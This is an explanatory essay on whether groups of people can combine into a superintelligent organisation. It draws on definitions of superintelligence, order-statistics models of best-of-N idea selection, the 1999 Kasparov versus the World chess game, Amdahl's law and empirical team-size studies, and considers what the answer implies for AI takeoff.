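# Whether people could combine into a superintelligent organisation, and what the answer means for AI takeoff

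## What it would mean for an organisation to be superintelligent

A large aircraft manufacturer can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. If the same company had to win a game of Go, it could do little more than let its strongest player play. Both tasks consist of thinking, and the company has the same thousands of people available for each, but combining their thinking helps much more with the airliner than with Go. This difference lies behind a long-running dispute about whether an organisation, meaning any group of people who work together under some structure, can be more intelligent than any person. The claim examined here is that people cannot combine into a superintelligent organisation, however many of them there are.

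The dispute comes mainly from debates about artificial intelligence, where some writers say corporations are already superintelligent and others deny it. Two arguments in those debates depend partly on who is right. The first is about *takeoff*, AI's progress from roughly human level to far beyond it, which people call fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The second is about *value loading*, which means giving a powerful system the goals its makers, or humanity, would want it to have.

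### What counts as superintelligent

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills, wisdom and creative scientific work among those fields. Such an intellect could be a single computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, he argued, they are not intellects and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

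The first ground is close to a stipulation, and anyone who thinks a company is an intellect will deny it. The second is a factual claim, and it is stronger than it first seems. One could object that a scientist can speak for the community, but then the conversation is with the scientist. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's later book, gives a parallel case. When someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can step in as quickly as any person could. The chain did its own problem-solving earlier, perhaps by months or years, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. An organisation can therefore act at human speed through its members, but any extra intelligence it has works much more slowly.

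*Superintelligent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a stricter definition. It grades performance on any class of problems at five levels: infrahuman (worse than most people), par-human, weakly superhuman (better than everyone most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a significant margin) and optimal. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Optimal is included because nobody can improve on perfect play in games like noughts and crosses. A superintelligence should also be *efficient* relative to every person and every human group. Epistemic efficiency means no human can spot a predictable error in its estimates, and instrumental efficiency means no human can find a better plan for achieving its goals than the one it chose. Corporations have difficulty meeting these two conditions.

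### Thinking more and thinking better

Far below superintelligence there is a humbler achievement, *stacking*: combining many minds so that the whole thinks better, and not merely more, than its best member. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, has a formula for something very near it, adapted from research on human groups. Let $f_i(x)$ be what member $i$ produces alone on task $x$, and let $g$ be what the group produces under an interaction structure $\mathcal{I}$, that is, some pattern of who exchanges what with whom. Collective intelligence is present when

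$$g(f_1, \ldots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_{i} f_i(x).$$

The study also requires the group to do this without a predefined hierarchy or protocol. Organisations consist largely of hierarchy and protocol, so that condition has to be dropped for them, but the rest still applies. The right-hand side is the maximum rather than the average because a group that only beats its average member could have done as well by listening to its best one. Structure also matters in its own right, since a thousand agents who never read each other's work do not form an organisation, however able each of them is.

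Whether an organisation satisfies the inequality can depend on the scale used to compare it with its members. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (AI Impacts, 2016) gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. The practice easily beats its best therapist on the number of patients seen, but not necessarily on how well each patient fares. A hospital is a less clear case, since it treats more kinds of illness than any doctor could learn to treat, yet each operation may go no better than its surgeon can make it go. From a preliminary look at the experimental literature, AI Impacts concluded that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence, but this leaves open whether they outperform their own best member.

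Stacking by any margin satisfies the formula, so a group can satisfy it without being superintelligent. For example, two chess players stack if together they play slightly better than the stronger of them.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence might take. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent; the gap between humans and other animals illustrates such a difference. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current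 cognitive system", according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*.

*Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms to the ways a baker can be better, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It suggests that the collective form looks more like a means to the other two than a separate way of being better, which seems right. Everyone agrees that adding people yields more thinking, so the question is how often it also yields better thinking.

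Bostrom thought the forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is suited to, but share the same "indirect reach", because any one of them could eventually create the others. A group that could never think a deeper thought than its best member might still build a machine that could. Building such a machine would not by itself make an AI company a deeper thinker.

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, compares corporations with each form of superintelligence. It finds them closest to the collective form, since they can do tasks far beyond any individual as long as the tasks break into many human-sized pieces. It says they lack speed, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and quality, because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded.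 The claim about quality matters far more to the debate, but it rests on a thought experiment and is less certain than the claim about speed, which is hard to doubt.

Today's organisations do not qualify as superintelligent even on the form that fits them best. The definition sets the bar above "any current cognitive system", which includes present-day firms, governments and research communities, so being large and capable is not enough. Bostrom wrote that any present-day collective would need a very great degree of enhancement to become a collective superintelligence, and he tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century. On his account, humanity's collective intelligence grew by very large factors over prehistory and again over recorded history, and its current level might count as approaching superintelligence if measured against the Pleistocene. His account allows that organisations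 outthink individuals, but it reserves the word for something roughly as far beyond the present world as the present world is beyond bands of hunter-gatherers.

That is a sensible choice for a book about what comes next, but a threshold that moves with the date, and is higher for groups than for single minds, cannot by itself explain why crossing it should have any special effect. If an AI that outperforms every individual human would transform the world abruptly, we need to explain why organisations that outperform every individual at so many things have not. There may well be a good answer, but it has to come from how organisations work, not from the definition.

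### Superhuman at some tasks, human at the rest

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* examines which properties of an advanced agent corporations have in full. It concludes that corporations are superhuman on tasks that many people can work on in separate pieces at once. On other tasks, they range from below human level to what Arbital calls high-human, roughly the level of the best person they can find for the job.

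Corporations consist of people, so they have most human abilities, including general intelligence, a strategic view of the world and the ability to model other humans and deceive them. They also work at human speed, and adding staff doesn't speed up a serial task, because each step needs the result of the one before. Corporations also fail both efficiency tests. A person can often see a better strategy for a company than the one it is pursuing. A large company's share price may be an efficient estimate, but that doesn't make the company efficient. The price often drops after the company does something stupid, which means that outside investors judged the decision better than the people who made it.

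Arbital's most consequential judgement is that big-picture corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. It holds that corporations are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often worse than their chief executive. If so, organisations are weakest at choosing what to do, which is the ability people would most fear in a superintelligence.

All of this is informed judgement based on a few well-chosen examples, not on measurements. It also risks being circular, because without an independent way to tell which tasks can be done in parallel, any task a company does well could be classed as parallel after the fact. A rough test is whether a manager could assign the pieces before knowing how any of them will turn out. Designing an airliner partly passes this test, since the wing team needs to know some things about the engines but not everything, while a game of Go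 hardly passes at all.

### Corporations as artificial agents

The case on the other side starts from whether organisations are agents, rather than how clever they are. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argued that people who worry about a world full of artificial agents have overlooked the ones that already exist. He used the definition in Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation has goals, makes plans and spends resources to carry them out. It stores some of its knowledge in databases and memos, and most of it in the minds and habits of its staff. It draws inferences partly through fixed business processes and partly by letting individuals propose decisions, which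 other members check against the corporation's goals and values before anyone acts.

Kuipers argued that a corporation can be an agent distinct from its members, against the natural objection that people make all the decisions and "the corporation" is just a manner of speaking. His example was Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Apple and its most powerful member had been the same agent. He granted that one can describe the event as office politics among senior managers, but held that the politics is the mechanism by which the corporation decides, much as competing excitation and inhibition among neurons settle which downstream neuron fires. He allowed that the distinction vanishes in a tiny firm, and he included governments, unions and churches in the same category of agent. These organisations have no natural lifespan, and selection among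 them favours those that act to survive.

This is a good argument that large organisations are agents and that their decisions are not simply those of whoever is in charge. It does not get as far as superintelligence, and Kuipers did not claim that it did. He thought it unlikely that corporations are conscious, and he denied them imagination, the ability to picture a state of affairs that does not yet exist. In innovative design, he wrote, individual humans are far ahead of both computers and collectives, which is why "design by committee" is an insult. On that point he and Arbital agree. (AI has come a long way since 2012, so the half of the comparison about computers has aged worse than the half about committees.)

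*How to build a superintelligence* (2018), a blog essay, makes the stronger claim that "Groups of people are superintelligences", because groups are reasoning entities capable of tasks significantly beyond those of individuals. On this view, people have been able to build superintelligences for about 100,000 years and have done so constantly, but they have seldom designed them on purpose, and the results are often ad hoc and dumb.

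### How the yardstick decides the answer

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. A "dumb superintelligence" is a contradiction under Bostrom's definition but makes sense under the essay's, which requires only the ability to do *some* tasks that no individual can. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses the word for AI agents that generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. Without the requirement to be an AI, a big diversified company could arguably meet that standard. It would not meet Arbital's, because one employee with a better plan than the board's is enough to disqualify it.

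*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives the most demanding definition. It reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of such a collective is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, and perhaps ten or more times faster. The example limits the experts to 2010 technology because, with unlimited time and tools, they could first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem.

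No human organisation of that size can pass, because it would have to beat an ideally coordinated version of itself in a tenth of the time. Newer technology might give it an edge on particular problems, but could hardly do so on virtually all of them. This result follows from the definition alone, so it isn't evidence about whether combining people makes them more capable. If anything, there would be little reason to set the bar at the best group rather than the best individual unless combining people helped on many tasks. Genewein and colleagues use "collective" to mean the best that a large group could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". This allows for tasks on which ten thousand experts can do no better than the best of them working alone.

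They also mention an intermediate case, a system that performs at but not above human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, and say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. A large university or conglomerate comes close to that description because it employs experts in nearly everything. The biggest organisations might therefore meet this looser standard, even though the same paper's stricter one excludes all organisations by definition.

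### Three separate questions

Since the label can go either way, it is more useful to ask what organisations can do, and the question divides into three.

Whether organisations stack now is an empirical question, to be answered for each task by comparing the organisation with its best member. The answer may differ between choosing the best of many ideas, dividing up work, pooling judgements and building an understanding that no single contributor has.

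Better-designed organisations might stack where present ones fail. Bostrom counted networks and organisations among the possible paths to superintelligence, and *SRG 4*, from the same reading group, lists the improvements he had in mind as better communication channels, well-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of aggregating information. Poor results today do not settle the matter, because few organisations have tried very hard. Arbital notes that hardly any companies run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on how things will turn out, and suggests the reason is that the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. But if people really have been forming groups for 100,000 years under heavy pressure to do it well, their failure to hit on a design that stacks without limit is some evidence that none is easy to find.

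Kolt quotes the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's picture of superintelligence as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a collective of a great many AI models working together. If adding minds to a group keeps making it more intelligent, such a collective could be far beyond human level soon after its individual members reach that level. If not, it would get through an enormous amount of work, but its best ideas would be little better than those its best member could have had alone. Takeoff would then depend on improving the members, unless copies of an AI can combine in ways that people cannot. A superintelligence made of people would need the right goals as much as one made of software, so if organisations are superintelligent, or could soon become so, value loading is a problem even without AI.

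## Choosing the best idea out of many

The simplest way to combine minds is to ask everyone the same question and keep the best answer. This is called *best-of-N selection*, where N is the number of people who answer. It suits problems that are hard to divide, such as finding a business strategy or the central idea of a design, because each person thinks about the whole problem alone and the group works together only to choose the best answer.

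A group that chooses among its members' ideas can at most match the best individual answer on any single problem, and stacking requires more than that. But even the most capable member has bad days. If somebody else has the best idea on those days, a group that always finds and keeps the best idea will do better on average over many problems than any of its members would alone.

### How quickly the best idea improves

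The usual model treats the quality of each idea as a random draw from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. One idea scores below some value $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, where $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The best of N ideas scores below $x$ only if all of them do, and if the draws are independent, the probability of that is $\Phi(z)^N$. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best idea, whose average is

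$$E[\text{best of } N] = \mu + \sigma\, m_N, \qquad m_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a more general formula that also covers the second-best draw, the third-best and so on. The number $m_N$ is how many standard deviations the best idea can be expected to lie above an average one. A table from the University of Washington puts it at 0.564 for two people and 1.539 for ten. For larger groups, Chen and Tyler (1999), in *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples*, found that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/N})$ comes very close.

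A rougher formula shows how the gain grows with the size of the group. The chance that an idea lies more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like $e^{-z^2/2}$. The best of $N$ ideas should lie near the height that only one idea in $N$ reaches. Setting $e^{-z^2/2}$ equal to $1/N$ gives $z = \sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the group's expected gain over one person is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This formula overestimates the gain (for 100 people it gives 3.03 standard deviations, where the true figure is 2.51), but the gain does grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$.

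Suppose that ideas average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten ideas then scores 100 + 20 × 1.539, or about 131. The table below gives the same calculation for other group sizes, and repeats it with a standard deviation of 10. The last column has the results that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reported from a simulation of this model in *Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*

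| People | Expected best, σ = 20 | Expected best, σ = 10 | Miles's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 106 | 107 |
| 10 | 131 | 115 | |
| 100 | 150 | 125 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 132 | about 135 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 164 | |

Miles said his standard deviation was 20, but his results fit one of about 10. The discrepancy doesn't affect his conclusion that returns diminish steeply. The standard deviation multiplies the whole gain, so whatever its value, the gain over a lone person is only about 1.3 times as large for a thousand people as for a hundred.

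With the larger deviation, the second person adds 11 points, while going from 500 people to 1,000 adds about 4. Everyone on Earth together would beat the group of 1,000 by 63 points, with eight million times as many people. The gains shrink because each further standard deviation takes a larger multiple of people. By the rough formula, raising the best idea from three standard deviations above the mean to four takes around 30 times as many people, and from six to seven takes more than 600 times as many.

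Groups become much more reliable as they grow. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula by which the standard deviation of the best idea falls from 20 points for one person to about 7 for a thousand. About 99% of the time, a thousand people would produce an idea above 152 points, which one person manages about once in 220 tries. Miles was willing to call such a team superintelligent for this reason, but he pointed out that it would never have an idea that no human could have.

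The bell curve is also an assumption, and it may underestimate groups because it makes very good ideas extremely rare. If quality instead followed an exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the best of 100 ideas would average about 184 and the best of 1,000 about 230, with each further tenfold increase adding another 46 points. A distribution like this may better fit inventions or new businesses, where a few successes can be worth more than all the rest combined. Each extra person would still add less than the one before, but a large group would be worth far more than Miles's figures imply.

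### Where the model flatters groups

The model also overestimates the gain because it treats people's ideas as independent, which they rarely are. Colleagues who trained at the same universities and sit in the same meetings tend to have the same ideas and miss the same ones. If the quality of any two people's ideas on a problem has correlation $\rho$, selection can work only on the part that differs between them, and the expected gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the best idea from a thousand people would average 132 instead of 165, about as good as the best from a dozen independent people. An organisation can reduce the correlation, for example by hiring people with different backgrounds and having them write down their ideas before they talk to each other.

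The model also assumes that the group can recognise the best idea. If the group chooses the idea that looks best, and the correlation between how good ideas look and how good they are is $r$, the expected gain is multiplied by $r$. If $r$ is one half, the thousand people are back to 132, and if it is zero, they do no better than choosing at random. This calculation assumes that the judges' errors are random. The loss is greater if judges tend to mistake the very best ideas for bad ones, which can easily happen when an idea is good for reasons that nobody in the group understands yet.

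Miles's example was a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players ever. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where most professionals would not have considered playing, and a commentator at first took it for a mistake. Miles argued that a company playing Go would never make this move, because even if an employee suggested it, the people in charge would almost certainly turn it down.

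He somewhat overstated the importance of the move, which he said pretty much won the game. Professionals who later analysed the game found that control shifted back and forth several times. But he was probably right about how a company would have treated the suggestion. Professionals came to admire move 37, so people could understand it, but they needed to see how the game continued, which a group can't do when it has to choose beforehand.

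How much this limits a group depends on how hard its ideas are to check. Miles observed that anyone can tell a rocket design is bad once the rocket has exploded, but that seeing the flaw in the blueprints takes much the same skill as designing a rocket that works. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are far easier to check, because a computer can verify every step. A group with a proof checker could safely accept a correct proof that none of its members would have recognised as correct, and could invite proofs from thousands of strangers without judging how able they were. Its main remaining limit would be whether anyone could find a proof. People would still have to decide which theorems are worth proving, and whether the formal statement means what they intended.

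Corporate strategy is much more like the rocket example. It may take years to see that a merger was a mistake, and the company never finds out what would have happened without it. Collecting more proposals does little to help a board that can't tell which is best.

### The corporation that plays Go

In Arbital's version of the thought experiment, a company the size of Microsoft plays Go against the world champion in 2010, when no program could yet beat top professionals. The company loses despite its size.

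A company's strongest Go player would fall short of the world's best partly because the company has a much smaller pool to choose from. Under the model of selection, the best of 100,000 people should be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. These figures should not be taken literally, since few people take up Go seriously. Miles noted, using the computer game *StarCraft*, that a company could close this gap by hiring the best players. It would then play about as well as the best human, with no obvious way to play much better.

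It is less clear how much the other employees could add. They could all suggest moves on every turn and let the strongest player choose among them, which would surely prevent some oversights. But a player usually can't tell that a move is good without seeing why, and a player who can see why would often have found the move anyway. The company would also have to choose well a hundred times or more in a row, with each choice depending on the opponent's last reply.

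All this is plausible, but nobody has staged the match. The closest event was in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, when five leading Chinese professionals chose their moves together against a newer version of AlphaGo and lost. They may still have played better than the best of the five would have alone.

### Kasparov versus the World

Arbital and Miles both cite a much larger experiment, in chess. On 21 June 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, began a game on Microsoft's MSN website against anyone who wanted to play. Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries by the end of the game, but *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the usual number on any one day at about 5,000.

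Kasparov moved every second day, and four young coaches each recommended a reply: Etienne Bacrot, 16, who had become the youngest grandmaster in history at 14; Florin Felecan, 19; Irina Krush, 15, the US women's champion; and Elisabeth Pähtz, 14. Under the rules in Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999), people could vote for a recommended move or any other, and the World Team played the move with the most votes. Marko and Haworth estimated that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest used an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts.

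Krush became the most important of the coaches. On move 10 she proposed a queen move that no one was known to have played in that position. She writes in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) that she found it on an old pocket chess set, checked it with her trainers, introduced it on the bulletin board and wrote to Pähtz about it before the vote. The move won narrowly, and Kasparov later called it a great move. According to *Kasparov versus the World*, by the physicist Nielsen, she then kept a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each. She added to it from the bulletin board and from her correspondence with stronger players. From move 10 to move 50, the team played her recommendation every time, even when the other three coaches disagreed.

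After 50 moves, the team was still holding Kasparov to a draw. On move 51 the bulletin board favoured a king move, but an inferior pawn move narrowly won the vote, and some people claimed that they had rigged it. When Microsoft replied that this was impossible, team member Martin Sims single-handedly produced 5 percent of the vote for a queen sacrifice. But the position was still a draw until the team advanced a pawn on move 54. According to Marko and Haworth, a queen move would have kept the draw.

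Bacrot had recommended that queen move, but Krush and others on the bulletin board preferred the pawn advance, and the voters followed them. So the group rejected the right idea on the advice of the person whose judgement it had most reason to trust. The mistake was understandable, since the forced win it allowed was 83 moves long and Kasparov himself did not find it in his first analysis after the game. Four moves later, when the game was already lost, an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the bulletin board knew would lose quickly. The game ended on 22 October, after 62 moves, when 51 percent voted to resign.

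Arbital mentions Kasparov's victory as a sign that people gain little in such games by organising. Nielsen drew nearly the opposite lesson. In his view, no member of the team was as strong as Kasparov, but together they played better than any of them could have alone, and arguably better than anyone in history except Kasparov at his peak. The team also planned its moves in public, so Kasparov could read its plans, and he had strong advisers and chess programs of his own.

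The result supports neither reading very well. Nobody tested how the team's best member would have done alone with the same time and computers, so we can't tell whether the team played better than that member would have. The team could have lost to somebody stronger than any of its members whether it was much better than its best member or no better at all.

A chess player named Steven, commenting on Nielsen's essay, argued that the team's resistance was less surprising than it seemed. With a day for each move, people can look up openings and try out moves on a real board, which removes much of Kasparov's usual advantage. Steven also put Kasparov's rating only about 150 points above that of Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who shared his analysis with Krush. Under the standard rating formula, a player 150 points weaker should score about 30 percent, counting draws as half, so Khalifman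 might have played Kasparov closely on his own.

Steven also thought that three grandmasters well below Kasparov's level would be favourites against him at this pace if they analysed together. If he was right, chess players can combine to play better than any of them could alone, but it takes a few experts who test each other's ideas, and the other 58,000 people matter much less. Another commenter, Brian, who had voted in the game, recalled that by move 18 he had stopped reading the other coaches and just followed Krush. Nielsen replied to Steven that a fair number of people besides Krush had made significant contributions. The mass of voters did little harm. On one move, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves, but bad votes mostly scatter over many different moves. The theory of majority voting explains when errors cancel in this way.

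Crowds have had mixed results against other champions. An earlier team had lost badly to the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, and Nielsen attributed the 1999 team's stronger performance to better coordination. In 2024 Viswanathan Anand checkmated a crowd of around 70,000, according to Paul in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 more than 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, in a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. On move five, 35 percent voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and the move they played won by only 700 votes, as TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. One of their five coaches said that the team later became more organised and began watching for popular moves that might lose the game.

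The biggest crowd, more than 225,000 players, lost to Levy Rozman, an International Master, which is one rank below grandmaster. *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves* reports another defeat. If size were the deciding factor, the crowd that faced Rozman should have done best, since it was the largest and had the weakest opponent. The 1999 game suggests that it helps to have someone like Krush collecting and testing the ideas, but a handful of games under different rules can't establish what does matter. The recent games are also weaker evidence about human thinking, because any voter can now consult a free program that plays better than Carlsen.

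## Dividing the work among many people

Best-of-N selection discards every answer but one. When a problem has separable parts, a group can give the parts to different people and use all of their work, as an aircraft manufacturer does.

### What specialists add

Designing an airliner takes knowledge of aerodynamics, structures, engines, electronics and many other fields. Suppose there are ten such fields and each takes ten years to master. One person would need a century to learn them all, but ten specialists can learn one each in a decade and together know more than any one person could.

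Dividing work among specialists mostly widens the range of work an organisation can do. Specialists get better at their own part through practice, but their ability still limits how good that part can be. If designing an aircraft's wing requires an idea that no wing engineer could have, the engine and electronics experts are unlikely to come up with it.

Dividing the work also raises *throughput*, the amount of work a group finishes in a given time. Even an engineer who had mastered all ten fields would not live long enough to specify and check every part of a large aircraft.

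Work on aircraft and rockets divides well because engineers can describe how the parts meet without describing the parts themselves. The wing team needs to know an engine's weight, thrust and mounting points, but not how its turbine blades stay cool. Such an agreed description is called an *interface*, and as long as both teams keep to it, they can work at the same time. Engineers can also test many parts separately, for example by running a rocket engine on a stand or bending a wing until it breaks. They therefore catch many faults before assembly and know which team has to fix them, which makes it less important to spot every flaw in the blueprints.

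Other tasks can't easily be divided this way. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of chimpanzees, which hunt together but crack nuts alone because two animals can't easily share the precise handling of a nut and a stone. Choosing a move in Go is also hard to divide, since the player has to consider the whole board at once.

### Steps that have to wait

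Even developing an airliner involves some steps that must be done in order. Engineers can't analyse a test flight before it happens. A heavier engine needs a stronger wing, and the extra weight of the wing may then call for more thrust, so the teams have to revise their designs several times.

*Amdahl's law*, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a group can gain when part of a job is serial. Let $s$ be the serial share of the work, and let one person take one unit of time to do the whole job. A group of $N$ people still needs time $s$ for the serial part. At best it finishes the rest in $(1-s)/N$, so

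$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}.$$

If a tenth of a job can't be divided among people, a thousand people finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one person, and no number of people can finish it more than ten times as fast. If the job would take one person ten years, a hundred people need about 13 months. Adding 900 more people saves about a month, bringing the time down to a year and three days.

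| People | Speed-up, s = 0.1 | Speed-up, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |
| No limit | 10 | 100 |

The law assumes that the job stays the same size, but organisations often use extra people to take on a bigger job. Suppose a project has one year of serial work and nine years in which people can work side by side. In those nine years, a thousand people do 9,000 person-years of work, where one person would do nine. Over the whole project they get about 900 times as much done as one person would, but the project still takes ten years.

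*Latency* is the time a single piece of work takes from start to finish, and adding people improves it much less than it improves throughput. A group cannot react faster than the slowest member whose input it needs. Suppose a decision needs the agreement of 20 people, each of whom has a 95 percent chance of replying within a day. If they reply independently, there is only about a 36 percent chance that all 20 will answer within a day. If each has to wait for the one before, their delays add up. A large group is likely to include someone unusually slow for the same reason that it is likely to include someone with an unusually good idea, and it has to wait for the slow person if it needs everyone's answer.

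Organisations can soften this in two ways, although neither makes anyone think faster. People can work in shifts so that a serial job continues overnight, but they lose some time at each handover. An organisation can also make decisions in advance and let one employee act on them, as Target does with shoplifters.

### Keeping everyone informed

Amdahl's law leaves out the time people spend keeping each other informed. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of organisations made up of AI agents, has a simple model of the cost that applies equally well to people. If each link takes up a fraction $c$ of a person's time and everyone talks to everyone, each person spends $c(n-1)$ of their time coordinating. The group as a whole then has

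$$n\,\bigl(1 - c(n-1)\bigr)$$

people's worth of time left for other work. Suppose $c$ is 1 percent, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. The time left over is greatest at around 50 people, who get as much done as 25 people who never had to talk. A hundred people get as much done as one. (Real groups don't keep up every link. Even among AI coding agents, *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that the steep growth in messages was mostly an opening handshake.)

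The best-known statement of the problem is *Brooks's law*, from Frederick Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), a paper on open-source software, attributes this to the growing effort of coordinating larger teams. More immediately, newcomers to a late project have to learn how it works from the people who were busy finishing it.

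Companies avoid most of this coordination through hierarchy. If everyone except the head of a thousand-person company reports to one manager, the number of links falls from 499,500 to 999. In the *Avalon-M1* model, the average share of time spent coordinating becomes $2c(n-1)/n$, which stays below 2 percent in the example above however large the company grows.

But managers can't pass on everything they hear. Suppose a thousand people each write a one-page report, and each manager condenses ten pages into one. Three levels up, the head of the company reads a single page. Each manager has to guess what matters, and a detail that looks minor in one department may be what another needs. If two engineers have no common boss below the head of this company, a message between them changes hands six times. If each person passes on 90 percent of the relevant detail, about half of it arrives. The loss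 can be worse if conflicting incentives lead people to distort the message.

Longer reports help only partly, because people can take in only so much, and *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* notes that denser signals are more prone to error. Arbital suggests that some problems may require "one BIG brain using high internal bandwidth". Hiring more people doesn't give an organisation such a brain, because they have to put their thoughts into words before anyone else can use them.

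### What happens when teams grow

These models show why adding people might stop helping, but not when it does. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned paid online workers to 47 teams of between one and 32 people. Each team had an hour to read 1,567 tweets about a 2012 typhoon in the Philippines and map the damage. People in the largest teams put in about 30 percent less effort than people working alone, and spent more of it on the easy job of discarding irrelevant tweets. Many complained that there were too many people to coordinate. The larger teams still made better maps, and the largest did about as well as a group of volunteers who had mapped the same typhoon over a twelve-hour period in 2012.

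A larger team might do better only because it has more workers, so Mao and colleagues also pooled the reports of people who had worked alone. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, teams of 16 or more averaged 0.535, and pools of similar size averaged 0.348. Small teams generally did worse than the pools. Duplicates and errors lowered the scores of the large pools, whereas members of a real team could see and correct them. An editor might have removed many of these from the pools, so the experiment may overstate the benefit of working together. It also included only eight teams of 16 or more. Still, people with an hour, no boss and no experience managed to coordinate, at least on a task that divides easily.

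Software is harder to divide, because a change to one part of a program can break another. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, with teams of two to 1,711 developers. Holding the pattern of collaboration constant, they found that doubling a team's size was associated with 22 to 30 percent less output per member, so total output still rose by 40 to 56 percent. If the same held at every size, output would grow roughly as team size raised to a power of 0.5 to 0.6. The parallelisation exponent (λ) describes this kind of relationship in models of research.

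That is a steep loss, but it is much milder than Brooks's law, under which adding people reduces total progress. It may also overstate how much crowding slows each developer, because the count of team members includes anyone who contributed during a 42-week period, and popular projects attract occasional contributors who lower the average without slowing anyone down. The volume of code people change also isn't a good measure of how well they think. Developers got less done when more of their edits were to other people's code. This result is more telling, because it is what one would expect if the trouble comes from parts of a project that depend on each other.

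*Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with four programs for extracting project histories. The numbers varied, but the conclusion that larger teams produce less per member held with all four.

Two earlier studies by researchers at ETH Zurich disagreed about whether people produce more when more of them are active on a project. One found that output per person rose with the number of active people in 104 of 164 projects, while the other, in one of its main analyses, found that it fell in all 58 of its projects. Gut and Goldman (2024) reran both studies in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*. They traced part of the disagreement to project size, since the first study covered mostly small projects and the second only those with more than 50 contributors. Differences in method mattered more. The first study had apparently dropped every period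 without a statistically clear trend, which removed the results near zero, and the second study's results depended heavily on a project's first few days.

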